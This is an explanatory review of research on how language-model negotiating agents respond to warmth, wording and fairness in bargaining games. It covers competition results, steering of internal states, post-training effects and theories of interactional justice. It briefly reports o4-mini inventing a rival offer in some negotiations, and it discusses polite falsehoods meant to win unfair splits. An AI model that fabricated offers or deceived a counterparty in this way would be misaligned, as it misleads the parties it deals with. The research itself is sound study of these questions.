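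The same difficulty affects the finding about deals. A warm agent may reach more deals because it accepts offers more readily, even if its manner has no effect on the other side. In the chair negotiation, for example, Mr. Nice Guy was the one that accepted.

Agents that faced a warm partner got better terms than agents that faced a cold one. When they reached a deal, 50 extra points of warmth in their partner was associated with a gain of about $6. This is the same $6 that the warm agents lost, so it isn't independent evidence. But if warmth made models accept worse terms, and warm agents were otherwise no softer than cold ones, the warm agents' partners should have ended up with less.

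In Vaccaro and colleagues' study, every agent met every other agent, so easier opponents can't explain the warm agents' results. However, the entrants wrote all of their agents' instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have given better advice about preparation or told the agent to compromise sooner. Adjusting for dominance removes only part of these other differences. In any case, warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in what agents gained from a deal.

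In the transcripts, warm agents thanked their partners more often, used more positive language and asked more questions. All three were associated with reaching a deal, but none measures manner alone. Questions can reveal what the other side wants, and an agent that has just received a good offer has more reason to thank its partner.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the competition, describes two entries with very different styles. One, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it gained little. They may have objected to its tone, but its ruthless tactics presumably included bad offers, which a model that cared only about money would also walk away from.

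The other entry, "Therapist 2.0", was meant to put building rapport first and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and satisfied its partners. This suggests that an agent can be warm and still get good terms. But the example was selected for a press release, so it may not be typical, and learning a partner's priorities by listening gives an agent an advantage unrelated to politeness.

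Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. Walsh quotes this in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* as a caveat, not a result of the competition. If Curhan is right, warmth should matter little in the ultimatum game, where a responder who rejects the offer gets nothing, whereas the buyer of the chair could go to a furniture store instead.

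### Bargaining with and without words

If friendly or persuasive messages generally won better terms, removing them should change the price. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a house sale, one in which the buyer and seller wrote whatever they liked and one in which they exchanged only numbers. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit.

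Each of four OpenAI models negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

| Negotiators | Median price with words | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |

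Removing the words lowered the median price by $500 at most, or 5 percent of the $10,000 between the two limits. It also shortened the negotiations by 0.2 to 0.6 turns on average. When they could use words, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini relied heavily on building rapport, and o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7 percent of its negotiations. These tactics seem to have had little effect on the typical price.

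In other experiments with the house, Shah and colleagues varied each side's bargaining power and whether the prompt included details about the house and recent sales nearby. For o4-mini, including these details raised the median price by $10,000 in two of the six scenarios. Facts in the prompt could therefore move the price across the entire range. The models were free to talk whether or not the prompt included the details.

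The comparison with numbers-only bargaining is still a weak test of courtesy. Both sides were copies of the same model and both could send only numbers, so if friendliness helps buyers and sellers equally, the two effects would cancel out. Two of the models also settled at $225,000, the least the seller could accept, so a friendly buyer could not have got a lower price. A better test would let only one side write freely. Shah and colleagues also did not vary tone, and limiting bargaining to numbers removes reasons, questions and lies along with politeness.

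### The same negotiation in another language

Changing the language of a negotiation also alters its style but not its payoffs. *The Language of Bargaining* tested this in 4,320 games between older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. A third of the games were ultimatum games over a sum such as 100 units.

| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate | Responder's average payoff |
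|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% | 33.4 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% | 35.3 |

The comparison between English and Gujarati is the most informative, because the average first offer was almost identical but the acceptance rate was nearly nine percentage points lower in Gujarati. Punjabi also had a lower acceptance rate than English, but its proposers offered less, which could explain the difference. Neither player's average payoff differed significantly from English in any of the three languages. The language therefore had a clearer effect on whether the models reached an agreement than on how they divided the sum.

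Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, found a larger difference in the opposite direction. They had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a buyer and a seller with private target prices, haggle over 12 items based on ads from Craigslist, an American classifieds website. They varied the language (English or Korean), whether the seller urgently needed cash, and the buyer's persona (cooperative, headstrong or neither). They ran each of the 12 combinations three times per item, and 430 of the 432 negotiations produced usable results.

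| Buyer's persona | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The overall difference was 24.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15.7 to 34.7. The buyers' first offers were nearly the same in both languages. The sellers then conceded much more in Korean than in English, by about a third of the distance between the two targets, while the buyers conceded slightly less. If the buyer was aiming for $100 and the seller for $200, the average price would have been about $151 in English and $126 in Korean.

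These prices come only from completed deals, so they have the same problem as the competition's results. Only two of the 12 items sold at least once under every combination of conditions. Eom and Khandwekar warn against concluding that Korean gets buyers better prices in general.

Another model labelled the politeness of each message. Both languages contained many refusals and counteroffers, but the Korean messages softened them more often, especially those from sellers (11.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in English). The sellers also conceded more. A more accommodating seller would both soften refusals and accept a lower price, so the softer wording may not be what kept buyers negotiating. As in the competition, the more polite side got worse terms.

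The researchers translated the personas and the other instructions along with the conversation, so "headstrong" may be a milder instruction in Korean. The size of the difference also depends on an unusual result in English. Neutral buyers who faced a seller in no hurry reached a deal in only 4 of 36 negotiations, mostly because they treated their target price as a strict limit and walked away. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, Korean again led to more deals, but the difference was 13.9 points and its confidence interval extended to zero.

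Neither study shows that politeness caused the differences. Agreement rose in Korean and fell in Gujarati, but the games and models were different, and both languages differ from English in much more than politeness.

### Personas change more than manner

A persona used to study tone can also change how readily an agent concedes. Eom and Khandwekar told their cooperative buyers to concede readily, and they did. In English, with a seller in no hurry, all 36 reached a deal, but the average price was 94 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. If the buyer's target were $100 and the seller's $200, that price would be $194. A study that recorded only whether the buyers reached a deal would make cooperative agents look successful.

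A persona can also change an agent's manner less than intended. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave one agent a personality, such as very agreeable or very disagreeable, and paired it with an agent that had none. In the negotiation, the first agent was a buyer who wanted a refund, and the second was a seller who wanted the buyer to remove a bad review. The agreeable agents scored 10.3 on a measure of positive emotion words and the disagreeable ones 4.6, and each group scored nearly the same in small talk as in the negotiation. But when a language model rated the agents' personalities from the conversations, its ratings of agents with high and low levels of a trait differed less in the negotiation than in small talk.

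If a warm persona doesn't affect the price, the agent may not have been noticeably warmer while bargaining. A study of tone therefore has to measure the agent's messages. The competition measured thanks, questions and positive language in the messages, but its main results rely on ratings of the instructions.

### Separating warmth from the offers

More frequent agreement has the most support of the three possible effects of a warm manner. Warmth was associated with more deals in all four of the competition's negotiations, and the study of Gujarati shows that acceptance can change while the average offer stays the same. Greater satisfaction seems to come mostly from reaching a deal. There is no good evidence that warmth gets a model to accept worse terms, and warm agents in the competition usually got slightly less from each deal. None of these studies changed one side's courtesy while keeping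 its offers fixed, so they haven't shown that courtesy alone causes any of the three effects.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose assigning agents levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and testing many combinations. They note that experiments with people have given conflicting results. In one, communicating warmly while bargaining over a fixed sum led to worse economic outcomes. In another, deliberately displaying positive emotion made people more likely to close a deal and win concessions. Each study compared only a few broad styles, whereas agents could cover the whole range and keep to their assigned style even when the other side was hostile.

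This would solve the problem that the competition's entrants chose how warm their agents were, but a warm agent could still make more generous offers. Vaccaro and Curhan define warmth partly as concern for the other side, and an agent with more of that concern may well open with a better price.

Even a small difference in the opening price could matter a great deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The final agreements depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the agents had been told to value. Sellers were also accommodating without any special courtesy from the buyer. When only the seller had information about the buyer's priorities, it used that information to give the buyer more of what the buyer prioritized, and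 ended up worse off than it would have without it.

A warm agent that opens $1,000 lower could therefore finish with a lower price even if its manner had no effect. To measure the effect of manner, researchers would have to set the offers in advance and change only the words around them, as Li and colleagues did with the Werewolf players' statements.

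## Can a model's internal workings or training show why it accepts?

The experiments described so far changed a model's input and recorded its answers. Other researchers have looked for the cause of a model's decision in the reasons it writes, the numbers it computes before it answers, and the training that turned it into an assistant.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

If a model writes "Accept" before explaining why it accepted an offer, its explanation will tend to fit that answer, whatever produced the answer, because each word depends on the ones before it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* makes this argument and treats such explanations as narratives, not as records of how the model decided. Araujo and Uhlig's models, for example, described very different divisions as fair.

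A model's written reasoning can disagree with its answer even when the reasoning comes first and can influence the answer. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It wrote that it couldn't receive money and that the user might be testing it, and concluded that it should respond "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. Chance can't explain the mismatch, because the researchers had their models always pick the most probable next word.

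In another example, the researchers knew the cause of the model's answer because they had created it. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and it answered "Indifferent". When they shifted its internal state in a direction associated with fear, it chose the $100. The model wrote in its reasoning that "the user is writing in a way that's making me panic", although the question was neutral and hadn't changed. The reasoning was repetitive and broke off mid-sentence, so the shift may have disrupted it more generally. A model can evidently attribute an effect to a message's wording when the wording didn't cause it, but one example can't show how often this happens.

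A model's written reasoning sometimes shows the real cause of its choice. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it chose to save one life for certain over an option that would save at least three. It calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but its reasoning kept returning to the instruction. When the prompt told it to act angry, it chose the second option.

A model's stated reason for accepting is therefore a guess to test. If Agent B writes that it accepted four tokens because Agent A had more tasks, and that reason is correct, B's answer should change when A has fewer tasks.

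### How researchers change a model's internal state

Each layer of a language model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation or internal state. Researchers can record these numbers, change some of them and see whether the model's answer changes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 and the other has no say. They started with two prompts that differed by one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent with "generous", 22.1 percent with "selfish" and 46.4 percent with neither word.

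The researchers then subtracted the internal state after the selfish prompt from the state after the generous one. Suppose a state consisted of only two numbers and was (4, 1) after the generous prompt and (1, 3) after the selfish one. The difference would be (3, −2), which is the direction from the selfish state to the generous one.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, and most are hard to interpret individually. Zhang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express each state as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as sadness or the idea of splitting something in half. From more than eight million features, they selected 2,048 that differed most between the two prompts and also differed in the same direction in eight other pairs of prompts with different sums or wording.

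To test whether features that differ between the two prompts affect the decision, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded after the selfish prompt. Doing this for the features relatively more active in reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems, lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. The drop was 1.0 point for features relatively more active in judgements about sentiment and stereotypes, and 0.6 points for a random selection of the remaining features.

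Finally, they added the difference to the model's state while it answered a prompt with neither word in it:

new state = old state + λ × difference

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the change. In the two-number example, if the neutral state is (2, 2) and λ is 0.5, the new state is (3.5, 1). A negative λ pushes the state in the selfish direction. Researchers call this steering.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* describes another way to find a direction. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B respond to ultimatum offers of different sizes and recorded its internal state each time. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the state to predict whether the model will accept. The probe has a weight for each number in the state, and these weights form a direction that the researchers can add to the state or subtract from it.

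### Steering a responder

Zhang and colleagues applied the direction they had found in the dictator game to several other games. In one, the model could send part of its money to another player, who would receive three times the amount sent and might return some. The model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when steered toward generosity and 2.8 percent when steered toward selfishness.

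They also asked the model for the smallest ultimatum offer it would accept. They show the size of the effect only in a graph, but describe the pattern as similar to the one for offers. Steering the model towards generosity therefore seems to have made it demand more as a responder as well as give more as a proposer.

This result favours a fairness standard over agreeableness, at least as an account of these features. Llama behaved as a model would if its standard had moved closer to an equal split, whereas a generally agreeable model would give more and settle for less.

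These features may have changed the model's answers for a reason unrelated to fairness. Zhang and colleagues labelled each feature by the ten words or numbers it most strongly promotes in the model's output, and counted it as a fairness feature if these included "fair", "equal", "half" or "50". The model had to answer with a number, so any feature that makes "50" more likely will change the answer.

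The researchers checked whether steering changes numerical answers in general. It had almost no effect on three puzzles, whose correct answers are 1, 5 and 7. But none of the puzzles involves dividing a sum, so they can't rule out that steering pushes answers towards half. A division in which one player has done 60 percent of the work would be more informative, because that player's equitable share would be 60 percent rather than 50.

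Steering Llama 3.3 70B with the probe could move the offer above which it began to accept from about 30 to 60 tokens out of 100. The unsteered threshold of about 30 tokens corresponds to an α of about 0.75 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the same model's stated minimum averaged only 10 percent.

A responder that follows the formula never rejects an equal split, so a stronger aversion to inequality doesn't fully explain why a model rejects offers below 60 tokens. Steering may have made the model greedier or more reluctant to accept any offer.

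The researchers trained the probe by labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". Because the model mostly accepted large offers and rejected small ones, the probe could have learned to recognise large offers. If so, steering may have changed how the model represented the size of the offer without changing its standard for accepting one. For example, a responder that accepts only offers of at least 30 tokens will reject 50 if its internal state represents the offer as 20.

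The label "altruistic" is also debatable, because a responder that accepts a low offer leaves the proposer with more money but may simply want the tokens. The two studies use similar words for opposite changes in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' "generous" direction apparently made a responder harder to satisfy, while the other study's "altruistic" direction made it easier.

Prompts could move the threshold about as far as the probe did. Llama 3.3 70B accepted offers of only 10 tokens when the prompt described it as altruistic. When the prompt included six worked examples of other decisions, the threshold ranged from roughly 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance. A model can therefore become much more or less accepting even when the offer and its wording stay the same.

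Steering shows that a feature can change a decision, but not that it normally does. The researchers also boosted a feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions", which then became the most active feature in the model. Without steering, it was not among the ten most active features. The top features in that case related to payoffs, cooperation and competition, and the language of offers. They suggest that the model identified the kind of problem it faced, but they don't explain why it accepted.

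### Split, courtesy or both?

Neither study included messages with its offers, so neither can show whether the features respond to courtesy. A feature that raises acceptance might be active when the share is large, when the wording is polite, or both. If it responds to both, boosting it would change the decision without showing which one mattered in an ordinary offer. To find out, researchers would have to record the feature's activity on offers with the same split but different wording.

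The closest evidence comes from features that Zhang and colleagues classified as sentiment. Their positive words include "thanks" and "pleasure", and their negative words include "sorry" and "regret". Swapping the values of these features had little effect on how much the model gave away. But they chose the features because they differed between a generous and a selfish prompt, and neither prompt contained thanks or an apology. They also tested the effect on giving, and a feature that doesn't affect giving could still affect whether a responder accepts.

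Even if steering showed that a model was sensitive to wording, politeness might not be the cause. In a lottery test from *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, a prompt that described the model as "barely" risk-taking had no effect. Replacing "barely" with "slightly", which is equally polite, made the model prefer a 50 percent chance of 20 to 25 tokens to a guaranteed 50 tokens.

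### Base models and their post-trained versions

If post-training makes models agreeable, a base model should behave differently from the assistant built from it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs, but it tested how well the models predicted people's decisions, not what the models would choose themselves.

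Shapira and colleagues used a bargaining game in which two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. In some games, players could send messages with their offers. People who had not been told they were playing against language models had made 1,788 decisions to accept or reject offers. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to one of these decisions, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They then calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with people's decisions.

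| Decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 4 |
| Games with messages | 64 | 2 |
| Games without messages | 76 | 7 |
| First round | 32 | 61 |
| Later rounds | 82 | 4 |

The totals differ because the researchers excluded pairs if neither model predicted well or if either model gave the valid answers a combined probability below 80 percent on average.

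Base models predicted better than post-trained models about as consistently with messages as without, so special sensitivity to messages is unlikely to be the main reason post-trained models did worse. But the messages could contain arguments and information as well as courtesies, and the researchers did not vary the messages' tone.

The reversal in the first round is more relevant to an ultimatum offer, which also has no history. In that round, the post-trained model usually predicted people's behaviour better. Shapira and colleagues think that people follow norms more closely before they have had a chance to retaliate or build a reputation, and that post-training makes models predict such behaviour. They also report that post-trained models predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs on one-shot games with two options per player. However, the correlations they list for individual models in those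 games are all close to zero, so that comparison is hard to interpret.

The bargaining results are correlations with people's decisions, so they don't show whether post-training makes a model predict more acceptances. Suppose one model gives a 90 percent chance that a person will accept a 5:5 split and an 80 percent chance for 6:4, while another gives 50 and 40 percent. Their correlations would be identical, although the first model predicts far more acceptances.

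Some individual results are hard to explain by agreeableness. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions in the bargaining game, but the post-trained version, which Zhang and colleagues steered, had a correlation of −0.03. For the 70B version, the correlation fell from 0.39 to −0.27. A model that expected everyone to agree would have a correlation close to zero, whereas a negative correlation means that the model tended to consider acceptance more likely when people rejected the offer.

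### How training could make a model agreeable

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training favours answers that human raters approve of, which tend to be cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. Under a common form of this training, which rewards high ratings but penalises departures from the base model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the rating of an answer, β (beta) sets how strongly training keeps the model to its old behaviour, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A modest preference among raters can make a model much more likely to accept. Suppose a base model is equally likely to accept or reject an offer, raters score accepting one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent.

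We can't tell from the formula which answer raters would prefer. Accepting 6:4 is cooperative, but rejecting it might seem fairer, so training that rewards both cooperation and fairness could push a responder either way. Han and colleagues' models judged their shares of the treasure strictly, which shows that post-trained models don't approve of everything.

Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them worse at defending their own interests. They asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell everyday objects, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it would sell for $5.17 but pay $7.89. People typically ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it.

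To test whether the model assumed that a seller wants to get rid of the object, the researchers tried a version in which the object was an unexpected gift and someone else asked to buy it. The lowest selling price was still only $4.13, so they suspect that the model applies a norm of fair pricing. The low price is also consistent with a model that concedes too much, but Tak and colleagues didn't compare the model with its base version. None of these studies tested whether models that agree with users more readily also accept lower offers.

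### Emotions and the recall of known experiments

Studies have found that people reject more unfair ultimatum offers when they are sad or disgusted. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Qwen3-4B. They induced emotions by telling the model to pretend to have a feeling and by steering its internal state along directions derived from texts labelled by emotion. As in people, sadness and disgust increased rejections of unfair offers.

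Telling a model to pretend to feel an emotion can produce a demand effect, where the model makes the choice the user seems to want. One model, for example, turned down a gamble because the user wanted it to show fear. These instructions also often pushed choices to an extreme. Steering doesn't use such an instruction, so it is better evidence that an emotional state can change a decision, but its effects were generally smaller and less reliable.

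The ultimatum offers ranged from slightly to highly unfair and did not include an equal split, so sadness might have made the model more likely to reject any offer, not just unfair ones. In the dictator game, sadness also made the model give more away, which is evidence against a simple tendency towards negative answers. But researchers have reported that sad people divide money more fairly too, so a model that had learned the published findings would produce both results.

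Recall is especially a concern when the task is easy to recognise. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* calls the task an economic experiment and names the ultimatum game, and one of the features it activated was linked to descriptions of research studies. Tak and colleagues altered the stories in their tests of moral and social judgement so that the model was less likely to have seen them in training. The effects of emotion were less stable in these tests than in structured choices. Tak and colleagues attribute this to the altered stories leaving more room for interpretation, but recall would produce the same pattern.

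However, the models often failed to reproduce well-known human results. One of the most famous findings in behavioural economics is that people ask a higher price for what they own, but Qwen3-4B did the opposite. Zhang and colleagues note that people give away about 28 percent on average in the dictator game, while Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4 percent. If Llama was reproducing anything from its training, it was more likely the idea that an equal split is fair than the experimental results.

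## Is courtesy part of fairness or only its appearance?

Even if an experiment proved that a model rejects equal splits when they come with an insult, whether the model was responding to fairness or only to manners would depend on what fairness includes. If people have a right to respect as well as to a fair share, the model was responding to an injustice, but if respect only makes decisions look fair, it was responding to how the offer looked.

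### Respect as a right

The psychologists Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the idea of interactional justice in 1986. According to Colquitt, they argued that people expect respect, propriety and an honest justification from whoever carries out a decision. Greenberg divided this into interpersonal and informational justice in 1993. Researchers still disagree about how to classify interactional justice. Cropanzano and Rupp's *An Overview of Organizational Justice* (2003) reports that Bies counts it as a third kind, alongside distributive and procedural justice, while others consider it part of procedural justice. On either view, a manager who announces a fair pay rise with contempt has treated the employee unjustly.

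However, these researchers mostly studied what people consider fair, and people can mistake an unjust arrangement for a fair one or resent a just one. Fortin and Fellenz, in *Hypocrisies of Fairness*, point out that their field defines justice as perceived justice. If employees rate rudeness as unfair, that doesn't prove they have a right to courtesy.

Treating courtesy as part of fairness also requires a moral argument. Fortin and Fellenz suggest that the philosopher John Finnis's theory of justice is useful for organisations. For Finnis, justice aims at the flourishing of every member of a community, and part of it concerns what is fitting between two parties who deal with each other. Contempt is hard to defend on this account even when the shares are right, because it treats one party's good as if it doesn't count. Honest explanations matter for a more practical reason, since an employee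 who doesn't know why a bonus was small can't tell whether to object.

This is an argument for respect, which is more than etiquette. "Dear Agent B" is a convention, and another culture might show the same respect without any greeting. Telling people that their needs don't matter is disrespectful whatever the local conventions.

### Looking fair and being fair

In a 1990 article, Greenberg contrasted looking fair with being fair. A manager who wants the benefits of fairness can change how a decision looks without changing the decision. Fortin and Fellenz discuss an example from Joel Brockner, a management scholar, in which two companies lay off staff. One spends much less on severance than the other, but its managers explain the reasons properly and apologise sincerely, so it is likely to face fewer lawsuits. They also cite Robert MacCoun's warning that people's desire to be heard and treated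 with dignity leaves them vulnerable to manipulation by those who control resources.

Managers can also influence what employees regard as fair. They might compare this year's pay with pay three years ago and discourage comparisons with a competitor that pays more. An agent could similarly describe an offer of four tokens as one more than last time, which is true but doesn't show that four is enough.

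The two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, Bies and Greenberg both warned managers early on not to believe that an explanation could cover up a deception. Respect may still be part of justice even though people can fake courtesy. A proposer can also fake an equal split by offering five tokens out of ten and hiding two more, but we wouldn't conclude from this that equal shares are only an appearance of fairness.

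The warning does show that polite words are only evidence of respect, and weak evidence when the speaker stands to gain from them. Employees also care why a supervisor acts fairly. *It’s Not Only What You Do, But Why You Do It* (2021), which reports six studies of supervisors' motives for acting fairly, advises organisations to avoid giving supervisors a self-interested motive.

Even sincere courtesy doesn't replace a fair share. If company B owed its employees both an explanation and better severance, the explanation met only one of those obligations.

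### Three offers

Three offers show where the two views differ. In each, Agents A and B have ten tasks between them, each task uses one token, and a fair split gives each agent one token for each of its tasks.

| Offer | Are the shares fair? | Is the treatment fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 5:5 with five tasks each, delivered with contempt | yes | only if respect is not part of fairness |
| 6:4, and A truthfully says it has six tasks | yes | yes |
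| 6:4 with five tasks each, but A politely claims to have six | no | no |

The views disagree only about an equal split offered with contempt. If B has a right to respect, it has a legitimate complaint about the message, but that is not necessarily a reason to refuse the tokens, since B could accept them and object to the tone. In an ultimatum game, B would have to give up its whole fair share to punish the insult. Some people would do this and others wouldn't, and both could take justice seriously.

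When A really has six tasks, they make the 6:4 split fair whether or not A mentions them. Mentioning them gives B a claim it can check. This assumes a norm of equity. Under a strict norm of equality, 6:4 would still be unfair, however honest the explanation.

A reason can also be true without being adequate. Agent A's goal may really be to finish by Friday, but that alone doesn't entitle it to more tokens than agent B. The rise in critical cases in Binkyte's disaster example may also be a true but inadequate reason.

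The courteous falsehood is unfair on both views. The offer gives A 1.2 tokens per task and B only 0.8, so B is one token short. The falsehood also violates interactional justice, because Bies and Moag included honesty in what people expect. The view that courtesy is part of justice therefore doesn't justify a responder that knows the real number of tasks and accepts because the message is polite.

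### What wording can imitate

Agent A can use the same words for the truthful 6:4 offer and the false one, with only the task list differing. Informational fairness therefore depends on more than the wording. A responder that sees only the message cannot tell the two offers apart, so if it accepts the false one, it may have been deceived rather than indifferent to justice.

Employees are often in the same position. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that employees may know so little about how managers made a decision that they can judge it only by the managers' explanation. People who rate an explanation as more adequate also tend to rate it as more sincere. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that people may take tone, eye contact or remorse as a sign that an explanation is adequate.

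People can sometimes draw on other evidence. In a 1999 study by Rousseau and Tijoriwala, nurses were more likely to accept their hospital's explanation for a change if they had a good relationship with the hospital and their coworkers also accepted the explanation. An agent that deals with a stranger once has no such relationship and no coworkers to ask.

Binkyte suggests rating an agent's explanation partly by asking whether the rationale was "honest and sufficient". A model that rates the explanation without access to the facts can't check its honesty, so a high rating may mean only that the rationale sounded honest.

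*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes recognising missing information among its five dimensions of moral competence. By that standard, the best response to an unverified claim about tasks may be to ask for the task list. An agent that can only accept or reject cannot show that it noticed the missing information.

### When the recipient is a model

The argument for respect assumed that the recipient could be wronged. Binkyte writes that language model agents lack consciousness and moral experience. If so, "End of discussion" wrongs nobody when only Agent B reads it, and B's rejection is not a response to an injustice against B.

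This is why Binkyte judges agents' fairness by their behaviour. She points out that people also often judge fairness by surface features such as politeness, and that rude or unexplained proposals can delay cooperation between agents or reduce users' trust. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends a similar approach to artificial moral agents in general. He argues that older criteria assumed a transparent architecture, which language models don't have, and proposes ten functional ones instead, including sensitivity to context.

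Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, agree that people may judge fairness from superficial cues, but they argue that an algorithmic system should both satisfy formal criteria and seem fair to the people it affects. A courteous falsehood might seem fair, but it would fail a formal criterion that compared tokens with tasks.

The main objection to judging fairness by behaviour is that two responders can give the same answers for different reasons. One might compare each agent's tokens with its tasks, while the other looks for a greeting and the word "because". If fair offers usually come with courteous explanations, the two will usually agree. They will disagree when a fair offer comes in a curt message or an unfair offer comes in a courteous one.

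Haas and colleagues, a group of philosophers and researchers at Google DeepMind, describe this problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper. The paper distinguishes moral performance, or producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, or basing those answers on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the paper's "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

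Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases and changing both relevant and irrelevant details. Joshua May, one of the researchers, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. Planning a surprise party can make the lie acceptable, but the day of the week makes no difference.

### Testing competence through behaviour

These tests still rely on behaviour, but they measure how a model's answers change. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) used this approach with nine frontier models in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. In one of their three scenarios, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had previously declined one because of her budget. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts. They also varied the stakes, such as the price of the upgrade, which went up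 to half of her monthly pension.

No model was coherent in all three scenarios. Changing only the wording shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, though typical shifts may have been much smaller. The model with the 99-point shift almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, so it can't have been merely undecided. An undecided model would act about half of the time under every wording.

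Libert and colleagues assume that wording is morally irrelevant if it leaves the relevant features of the situation unchanged. For an offer between agents, the dispute is over whether wording can change those features. If respect is part of justice, replacing a polite message with a contemptuous one changes a relevant feature, and a competent responder might change its answer. Replacing a polite message with another that is equally polite and gives the same reason should not matter, whether or not respect is part of justice.

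Other evidence suggests that models recognise moral features more consistently. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases and changed the cases in three morally irrelevant ways. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the content stayed similar. This is compatible with the results of Libert and colleagues, because a model can recognise that a customer is vulnerable and still sell her the upgrade. Unfamiliar cases may also be harder. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Kilov and colleagues in which models did better than lay people on standard moral stories, but several did worse when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

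Stability alone doesn't make a responder fair either, since one that accepts every offer is stable. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes between whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered and whether it withstands the user's own premises. Training on self-rewarded moral arguments made models "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle. Such an agent might consistently accept a false claim when it is stated politely.

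Sophisticated moral language is not good evidence of competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used language that psychologists associate with the highest stages of moral development, but in some of them the stated justification didn't match the chosen action. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes questioning individual steps of a model's argument, on the grounds that imitated moral reasoning should fail when challenged. If Agent B wrote that four tokens were fair because A had more tasks, a researcher could ask what would follow if A had only five.

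Models may also process bad manners and injustice in much the same way. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 small open models using 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence.

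Attention heads are the components of a model that bring in information from earlier words, and the researchers identified the ones that most affected each model's moral verdicts. When the prompt included the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for the other norms as for morality. When asked which standard was at stake, the models favoured the right one for 81 to 92 percent of prompts. The models can evidently tell etiquette from morality, even though they use much the same components to judge both.

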